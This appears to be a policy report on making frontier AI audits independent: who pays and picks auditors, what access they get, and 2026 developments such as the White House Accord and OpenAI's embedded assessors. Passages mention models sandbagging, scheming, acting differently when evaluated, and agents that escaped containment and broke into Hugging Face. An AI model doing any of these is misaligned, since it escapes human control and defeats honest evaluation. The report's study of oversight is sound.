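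- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

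Towards the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could therefore check the auditors' reports against independent measurements, which studies of auditing can rarely do.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For airborne particles, they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% of plants above it. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the backchecks found only 19%. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors made up figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

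Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. They still misreported some results. For airborne particles, 39% of their readings fell just below the legal limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 out of 34 in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants in the new system than at its ordinary clients. This suggests that the new scheme did not simply attract more honest auditors. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that closeness to clients makes auditors biased whatever the incentives.

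Plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

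Only the worst polluters cleaned up, possibly because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator used its severest measures, threatening closure or cutting off the electricity, in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but seldom against plants slightly over it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

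### Which part of the reform worked

The trial introduced the four parts together, and Duflo and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each contributed because the sample was too small to test them separately. Raji and colleagues summarise the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool of government-distributed money instead of by the firm. That summary credits the source of payment with the combined effect of random assignment, higher fees, backchecks and bonuses. According to Duflo and colleagues, the pool also held funds raised for the study, not government money.

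There is some evidence about the separate effects of the parts. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise their timing, so something else might have changed at the same time. There are also tentative signs that a surprise backcheck at an ordinary client made an auditor more accurate afterwards, which suggests that checking also had its own effect.

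Duflo and colleagues argue that assigning auditors, paying them from a central pool, checking their work and setting an adequate fee depend on one another. Plants that can choose their auditor will shop for a lenient one even if a central pool pays. Checking auditors' work does little if a reputation for leniency still wins them business. An assigned auditor whose fee is below the cost of the measurements can't do them properly, and one who is well paid but never checked may skimp on the measurements and keep the difference. An AI audit scheme that copied only the central pool would therefore copy the part least likely to work by itself.

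Copying the whole package for AI would be difficult. The backchecks worked because a second team with the same equipment at the same outlet should get about the same figure, so the researchers could score each auditor. An overseer of AI audits could similarly have a second team rerun a fixed test, such as how often a model helps with dangerous chemistry. It is much harder to score an auditor's judgment that a developer's safety procedures are adequate, or a red team's claim to have searched thoroughly.

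Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. The Gujarat study had 42 firms to draw on in its first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a handful of specialised non-profits and government institutes, with perhaps a few hundred full-time staff between them, do nearly all the dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI. These organisations also specialise, with Apollo Research concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so random assignment could easily select an auditor without the relevant expertise.

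Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must first learn a client's books, and the same would presumably apply when an auditor must learn a developer's systems. They caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors, and that over a longer period the backcheckers might collude with the auditors.

### Evidence from other markets

No comparable experiment exists for the other markets that Raji and colleagues discuss, but the studies they collect mostly reach similar conclusions. In car emissions testing, the simplest case, owners who can choose where to have a car inspected tend to choose lenient inspectors and are less likely to return to a station that has failed their car. Stations therefore compete by being lenient. The result can be bad even if nobody is corrupt, because drivers with dirty cars will find the lax stations by trial and error.

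Selling other services to the same client worsens the conflict of interest, because the auditor has more business to lose. One of the studies found that testing stations with more opportunities to sell car owners other services were more likely to pass cars that did not meet the emissions standard. Another, by Causholli and others in 2014, found that financial audits were of lower quality when the client was willing to buy other services from the auditor in future. Murphy and Sandino reported in 2009 that pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when the consultants also offered those executives additional services. These are correlations, and a company with weak governance might both buy more consulting and get weaker audits.

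Not all the findings agree. In one study, cross-selling opportunities could lower the quality of audits required by law, but did not affect the quality of the independent expert reports that auditors gave to companies facing a takeover. The incentive to cross-sell might lower the auditors' fees instead.

Credit ratings are a closer comparison. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower commonly pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than its ratings team, which dealt with the business side. The gap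 between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. According to Raji and colleagues, another study found that ratings teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

The length of the relationship matters too. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Evidence that rotating auditors helps is mixed. One study of American financial audits found few benefits from changing the lead partner, except that companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years afterwards, perhaps because a newcomer notices things the predecessor had stopped seeing.

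Rotation also loses the knowledge an auditor has built up. Food inspectors who repeatedly visit the same plant learn how it works, though they also become easier to pressure or bribe. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor might need significant time just to understand the data behind housing adverts on a large platform. Frontier developers change their systems constantly, so the loss could be larger there. Rotation also achieves little if the next client wants a lenient auditor too. In Gujarat, auditors under a three-year limit still invented their readings.

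### Four points of developer control

Early examples of these problems in AI came from hiring software. HireVue limited the scope of its audit by ORCAA and released the results through its own public relations channels. Pymetrics, another hiring software vendor, helped to frame the questions in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit". Cooperation is useful because a company knows its own product and can explain it, but a company that helps to choose the questions can also steer auditors away from awkward ones without lying.

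Anderljung and colleagues turn such cases into a general requirement. To make external scrutiny independent, they argue, a developer must give up some control at four points:

- Selection and compensation: who chooses the scrutineers, and how they earn their money. A developer that controls this can reward friendly treatment.
- Scope and methods: which questions the scrutineers ask and how they answer them. A developer could declare an important question off-limits.
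- Access: what the scrutineers may see. Whoever grants access holds a veto in practice over the whole exercise.
- Post-scrutiny actions: where the results go. A developer that can stop a scrutineer from informing others can make the findings useless.

HireVue had influence at all four. An auditor can also be independent at some of these points but not others. For example, a university team that takes no money from a developer but needs its permission for each experiment is independent at the first point but not at the third.

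Anderljung and colleagues ask developers to give up only "some control" and leave the question of how much is enough to future standards of independence. They also want standard contracts, limits on unreasonable confidentiality terms, and bodies that can enforce conflict-of-interest rules for scrutineers.

Anderljung and colleagues' requirement on resources conflicts with their requirement that scrutineers be independent. They want scrutineers to earn enough to attract the best experts, and they recommend that developers provide the money and computing power, for example through credits for using the model. A developer that supplies these directly could threaten to withdraw them, which is the kind of influence the independence requirement is meant to remove. The two requirements can be reconciled if developers have to contribute but somebody else distributes the money, though Anderljung and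 colleagues do not spell out such an arrangement. This is harder to arrange for computing power, because only the developer can offer credits for a model that it keeps on its own servers.

They also suggest paying competing teams to expose a model's flaws. This resembles the Gujarat bonuses, but those paid auditors more for matching the backcheck, so auditors lost money by exaggerating pollution just as they did by hiding it. A team that earns more for each flaw has no such reason for restraint and might inflate small problems. That risk may be tolerable in a search for unknown dangers, where missing a flaw does more harm than a false alarm, but this is a poor way to pay someone to judge whether a model is acceptable.

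### What the proposals would change

Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the audit. They present these as alternatives, but the reasoning from Gujarat suggests that a fund also needs some way to assign auditors. Their oversight board could also ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. In the invented example, this ban would remove the $10 million of consulting but leave the audit fees.

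This goes beyond what Congress did after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited and put auditors under a supervisor, but companies went on choosing and paying them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, and Congress did not adopt it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors. AI researchers who ask for assigned auditors and common funds can therefore cite theory, many studies of biased auditors and one strong experiment, but no established system of this kind in finance. Public inspectorates, such as those for nursing homes, do separate inspectors from the organisations they inspect, but the state does the inspecting.

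Brundage and colleagues (2026) set out several possible payers for frontier AI audits:

- insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk;
- a fund that a regulator administers;
- firms in high-stakes or regulated sectors that build on the models;
- an industry-wide levy, which an industry body or an independent organisation would collect and spend.

They consider insurers and regulators especially promising, because neither gains from a flattering report. This is only partly true of insurers, which care about losses they may have to cover. Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as a flood of disinformation, might never lead to a successful claim. Insurers had also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, so it is doubtful that they would pay for audits in the near term. A levy can fund audits that cover more kinds of harm, and it keeps the cost on the industry.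 But if an industry body spends the money, the audited companies collectively become the auditor's client.

A public fund has weaknesses too. A government that wants its national AI companies to win may not welcome harsh reports, and officials need enough expertise to match auditors to jobs. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is too little evidence on any of them, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before the sector grows much larger under the present arrangement.

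### The case for letting developers pay

Companies in many industries pay their own auditors, partly because this makes it practical to audit large numbers of them. A law can require every listed company to have an audit without the state raising money or hiring accountants. Government inspectors often lack the staff to visit everyone, so they have to wait for complaints. When developers pay, the audit budget grows with the number of models, and a developer that wants a check before a launch can hire an auditor without waiting for a public body to create a fund.

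Client fees can also help auditors offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, which compete for the same people. Charitable funding does not cover many salaries at that level. It also seems fair for developers to pay for checks on products they profit from, though a levy would achieve that too.

Market discipline gives auditors some reason to be honest even when clients hire them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy were paid more, even in Gujarat, and they think reputation works better where a few large firms dominate. But they add that, judging by recent American history, even a very concentrated market does not keep reporting reliable without oversight. Competition on price can make audits faster and cheaper, but in Gujarat they were cheap because auditors left out part of the work.

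Brundage and colleagues propose ways to limit the damage when the audited company pays the auditor. Fees should never depend on the findings. Auditors should disclose their financial ties, and staff who move between developers and audit firms should observe a cooling-off period. The lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the audited company, which is a significant constraint because many frontier AI experts own shares in such companies. An audit firm should avoid relying on any one client for a large share of its revenue.

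Other professions often set the threshold for dependence on one client at 10% or 15% of annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that an AI audit firm could hardly stay under it. A firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that firms could take on other kinds of work to reduce their dependence. A higher threshold would be easier to meet, but it would allow firms to depend more on a single client.

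### Auditors without fees

METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do on their own, is funded differently, through donations and a small amount of contract income. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, a collaborative philanthropy programme. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR said it would use the money to develop tests of whether models can act as autonomous agents and to help companies and governments run them.

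In the invented example, this rule removes the fee, but the auditor still depends on the developer for access. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and noted that developers give it free use of their models, in several cases for general research as well as for evaluations. A developer could withdraw that access. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure on assessors in general, who may hesitate to publish a damaging finding if they need the developer's goodwill to see the next model. Barnes also wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, though its present rule is stricter.

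Donations can constrain auditors. Barnes reported that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, especially as AI companies rapidly raised pay. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 people. Charitable funders also choose which risks to study, and they may lose interest.

METR is funded mainly by donations and does not sell audits, but four competing developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed the danger of misaligned AI agents inside their own companies. METR's *Why donate?* credits independent funding with its freedom to choose the most promising research. That claim is expected on a fundraising page, but the report's choice of subject supports it. The developers took part voluntarily, however, and a donor-funded auditor has no way to make an unwilling developer take part.

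### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises four layers of control over its frontier models: technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the auditor or evaluator (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs*).

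This was a partial success for the proposals of 2022 and 2023, because leading developers publicly accepted that outsiders should examine their safeguards. But the commitments, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, do not specify who chooses the external auditor or who pays. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. Without another rule, each company will presumably hire its own auditor.

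The board committee resembles the audit committee to which financial auditors report under Sarbanes-Oxley. It puts some distance between the auditor and the managers whose work the auditor examines, which may help when managers want to hide a finding that the board would want to know about. It helps less when a harsh report would hurt the whole company. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the accord does not bar auditors from providing certain side services or place them under a public supervisor. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law might make sense later.

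Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected in November that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Avani Desai heads Schellman, an assessment firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter qualifications for auditors would probably suit her business, but her point is still sound. The accord does not rule out her example of a firm that helps to design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them, much as Andersen did at Enron.

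Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria and undergo independent quality review. Disclosure reveals a conflict of interest but does not remove it. Quality review comes closer to the Gujarat backchecks if someone repeats part of the work. Desai also points to a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. The service combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. More frequent testing should catch problems sooner, but it does not stop a client from replacing an assessor whose results it dislikes.

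## What auditors are allowed to see and do

Even an auditor whom nobody can dismiss learns little if the company decides what they see. All 13 schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed give auditors some kind of privileged access, but the company may still choose which documents they read, which staff they meet and when they visit.

### How companies shape what auditors find

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers has also carried out labour audits, which check working conditions. Raji and colleagues summarise a study of the firm's methods that found its audits omitted several major violations. The study's author blamed this partly on managers, who had screened the information and interviews before the auditors got to them.

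Companies can also prepare for a visit. A study of 205 hospitals in England's National Health Service found that patients considered the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Perhaps staff cleaned up for the inspectors, or perhaps inspections temporarily improve hospitals. Either way, an inspector who saw a hospital only then would overestimate how clean it usually is. Another study found that unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, although announced ones may be better at finding organisational problems.

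AI models complicate auditing because they may behave differently when inspected. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. An auditor may therefore need records of what the model did in ordinary use, as well as permission to test it.

Access can also be useless in practice. Social scientists who tried to work with Facebook received their data late and incomplete, without a clear guide to what the entries meant. One participant called it "the most frustrating thing I've been involved in, in my life". In another case the American Civil Liberties Union, representing fair housing groups, a trade union and individual job seekers, had to demand access to Facebook's advertising system as part of a legal settlement. (Researchers who test products without permission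 face legal threats of their own.)

### Nine kinds of access

For language models, Anderljung and colleagues list nine things that outsiders need. For details, they refer readers to *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a 2023 report by two of their co-authors, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager. The report examines what access outside researchers need and how developers could provide it through an interface. The table pairs each of the nine items with a question it can help answer.

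| Access to | What the auditor gets | Question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Automated queries, control over how the system picks each word, and the probabilities behind an answer | How does the model respond, and how often does it respond badly? |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on chosen examples | What could the model do if someone trained it for a harmful purpose? |
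| The base model | A version without safety training | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Model families and old versions | Models that differ in size, data or training | How do abilities grow, and what might the next model do? |
| Internals | The numbers that the model computes while it works | Why did the model produce this answer? |
| Training data | The data, or a description of their sources and cleaning | Where might a behaviour come from? |
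| Deployed components | The filters, smaller models and tools around the main model | How will the finished product behave? |
| Impact data | Data held by others, such as social media companies | What effects does the model have on the world? |
| Model information | Training method, computing power, internal test results | Does the evidence support the developer's claims? |

Customers who sample from a language model usually see only the finished text, but an auditor can also be given the probabilities behind it. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token it might write. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who reads 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.90. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate how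 likely that exact answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This only works for wording that the auditor has thought of.

The same numbers give perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. A very low perplexity on an obscure document suggests that the developer trained the model on it.

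Access to a family of models lets researchers measure how performance changes as developers add data and computing power, and extrapolate to a model that does not yet exist. Old versions are useful for the same reason, though developers often withdraw them. Anderljung and colleagues think auditors may not need the training data themselves if they have a good description of the sources and the cleaning decisions. The developer may not have data on a model's impact, so an auditor who wants to learn whether a model is spreading disinformation probably needs an agreement with a social media company.

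### Why a failed test proves little

Sampling the public version of a model gives only a lower bound on its capabilities. A wrong answer or a refusal may mean the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that safety training suppressed the answer, the auditor prompted the model poorly, or the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Write s(m) for the model's score when an auditor uses method m, where a method is some combination of prompts, tools and further training. The model's capability is its highest score over all possible methods. The auditor only ever tries some of them, so

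highest score over the methods tried ≤ highest score over all methods.

Take an invented test of 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. The public product answers 8 correctly and refuses most of the others. A version without safeguards answers 64, and the same version answers 71 after an auditor fine-tunes it on virology papers. The figure of 8 is a fair description of what an ordinary customer can get. But somebody who steals the model, or finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards, could reach at least 71. Even 71 is a lower bound, since a better method might raise it. (The inequality assumes a sound test. If the questions had leaked into the training data, the score could overstate the model's ability.)

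Testing the base model is only an approximate way to get around the safeguards. Strictly, a base model has had no fine-tuning, so it has not learned to follow instructions well either. Developers can instead train it further into a "helpful-only" model that answers any request, including harmful ones. This version is usually more informative for an auditor measuring misuse.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) took the argument further. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the calculations made with them. The auditor can then compute, rather than guess, which small change to a prompt would do most to bring out a forbidden answer. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as the code, documentation,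 data and the developer's own test results.

Their case is strongest for fine-tuning, because it directly tests what someone who stole the model could do with it. It is weaker for reading a model's internals. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ways of evaluating models from their internals were still in their infancy, and an auditor gains little from numbers that nobody can interpret. The outside-the-box material is the part of the proposal closest to what accountants and factory inspectors already see.

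### Security and structured access

The main objection to such access is the risk of leaks. Anderljung and colleagues worry that the model could be stolen, and that leaked details of its size, training method or capabilities could help someone else build a similar one.

The risk of giving auditors access depends on what they can access. Sampling adds hardly any risk if the public can already use the model. A helpful-only version is dangerous in the hands of anyone who can query it, even if the weights stay with the developer. Training code would mainly help a rival developer or a hostile government. It therefore makes more sense for developers to decide on each kind of access separately.

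The usual compromise is structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and the auditor works through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. The interface can return probabilities, accept examples for fine-tuning or run the base model without releasing the weights.

NIST already used a form of mediated access for its face recognition tests. According to Raji and colleagues, the agency protects vendors' models by having the companies run them through a custom interface. Raji and colleagues want similar access for auditors of AI products, limited to the scope of the audit and open only to auditors who have been vetted, perhaps by an oversight board.

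Face recognition is an easy case, though. One-to-one matching takes two photographs and returns a score, so one small interface can serve every vendor. An interface for auditing language models would need to support most of the operations in the table above, and those most useful to auditors also tend to expose the most. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that companies, a government body or a partnership between them could develop a research interface. A third party could run it, and access would depend on a researcher's expertise, independence and trustworthiness with dangerous information.

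A developer that runs the interface auditors use can see their questions and could train its next model on them. The auditors also have to trust that the model behind the interface is the one customers use. An outside operator would solve part of this problem, but it would need a copy of the model, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

Auditors can also work in the developer's offices on the developer's machines, where they can look at code and unreleased models that no company would send out. This arrangement is roughly what "embedding" means in the 2026 pledges. It makes theft harder, but it gives the developer even more control over the auditor's working conditions than an interface does.

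### What outside testers received before 2026

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4 in 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examined early versions of that model. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version. They found the versions they tried ineffective at copying themselves and surviving on their own. Given those limits, the finding was weak evidence about the model OpenAI released.

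Access later improved. In its answers to a safety survey, published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it gave outside testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (snapshots from the model's development) and the final launch candidates. The testers included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British AI safety institutes.

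The most detailed description is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). For GPT-5, the company gave outside organisations early checkpoints and some of its own test results. Where necessary, it agreed not to retain the testers' data, which addresses one of the worries about interfaces. Testers in cybersecurity and biology used versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports that this let them identify sandbagging and scheming that might not have been visible in the answers alone.

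Chain-of-thought access has become one of the things evaluators want most, but it isn't on the 2023 list. OpenAI does not mention giving outsiders the model's internals or training data.

OpenAI also doesn't describe outsiders fine-tuning a model, though it came close with gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to release. It wanted to know whether a criminal could train gpt-oss to a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking. Because few outsiders had the equipment and expertise to do the malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI did it itself and invited outside experts to review the method and results over several weeks. It changed the procedure after their comments and gave reasons for rejecting the recommendations it did not adopt. This was a sensible use of scarce experts, but they could only comment on the experiments OpenAI had run, and they had to rely on its account of how it ran them.

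By default, OpenAI gives testers information and models that it intends to make public, and it decides when a question is important enough to justify giving them more. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it released, the contract's own terms are confidential. A tester bound by such a clause might be unable to tell readers what it was forbidden to do, which they need to know to judge a report that found no problems.

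### Evaluating the company as well as the model

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) marks a change in what outsiders ask to see. Each of the four participating developers gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The developers shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

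Almost everything on the 2023 list concerns the model, but METR assessed companies, because an AI agent that works on the developer's own systems can do harm before any customer uses it. Whether it does depends on its permissions, who monitors it and how staff respond to warnings. The older audit schemes, some of which let auditors interview staff and read internal records, are a better guide to assessing companies than the ASPIRE list.

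In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and they published their findings in August. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team consisted of two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit organisation. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, though the magazine discloses this.)

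OpenAI allowed the team to examine internal records, which was substantial access by the standards of earlier years. But there was so much material that the investigators, in their words, "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Auditors with permission to read everything can still end up reading only a small part of it, especially when the records come from AI agents, which produce text far faster than people do.

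### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would do the same, and he promised the evaluators "employee-like access". In October METR wrote that, for experiments on unreleased models, this would ideally mean access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

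Anthropic moved first, announcing in September that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values (CNBC, 2026). It was also talking to METR and other non-profit groups about trying out parts of the idea. Anthropic pointed out that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without them, neither company's promise was specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept it.

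### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had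 implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Both feared the company would now pull back from METR.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes in full. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter on the need to keep models monitorable and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

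The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings, and the researchers have an interest in their own version. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and about what else happened, but both accounts include contact with outside evaluators.

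The dismissals harm auditing even if OpenAI had good grounds for each one, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor will say less. An auditor relies on employees to point out records it would not have known to request. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. A written rule on what staff may discuss with an auditor would have protected both employees and OpenAI, because either could have pointed to it.

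### What OpenAI's assessors received in November

OpenAI continued to work with METR, naming it on 16 November as one of its first embedded assessors, alongside Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

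The terms differ between assessors. Apollo and Transluce have described theirs in some detail, Apollo partly through UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Relevant code and datasets, records of training runs with reasoning and rewards, queries to intermediate checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview |
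| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves the staff and any further access; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Agreed access", which OpenAI has not defined publicly | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
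| Goodfire | Use its tools for reading model internals to monitor and debug training runs | Internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing. Helping a developer fix its training runs may well make models safer, but a firm that does so would be badly placed to judge the results independently. Arthur Andersen had the same conflict at Enron, where it was both consultant and auditor.

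The other three arrangements go well beyond what GPT-4's testers had. Outsiders will study training runs, unreleased models and the developer's own tests, which covers much of the ASPIRE list and some of what Casper and colleagues asked for. But none of the three amounts to employee-like access. Transluce says this about its own access, which it has less reason than a critic to understate.

Critics focused on the assessors' limited access to staff and internal communications. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a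 substantive conversation. That rule resembles the pre-screened interviews in the PricewaterhouseCoopers audits, and it is particularly awkward to adopt a few weeks after the dismissals.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors may ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for obtaining company statements about things they learn informally. Some limits are reasonable, since few employees of a large company can see everything and Slack messages contain personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety. But an employee who needs a document can usually ask its author, while an embedded assessor has to ask the company under assessment.

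The pilot does include some protections that OpenAI's earlier contract excerpts lacked. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This discourages OpenAI from refusing requests, because the public will hear of refusals. Transluce can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report. OpenAI also promised Apollo that it would not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is harder to enforce, since OpenAI can still refuse on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and Apollo would have trouble showing that the stated reason was a pretext.

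Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without a legal obligation, but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's September pledge. He pointed out that OpenAI did not mention the pledge and instead tied the programme to the White House Accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI could still use the pilot as a step towards the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but they have not finalised the terms.

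## Incident reports and legal protection for uninvited researchers

The assessors OpenAI admitted in November work under contract. Outsiders such as Buolamwini and Gebru had no contract and chose for themselves which products to examine. The 2022 and 2023 proposals would give such outsiders a public place to report harm and some protection from lawsuits and account bans.

### Choosing audit targets from complaints

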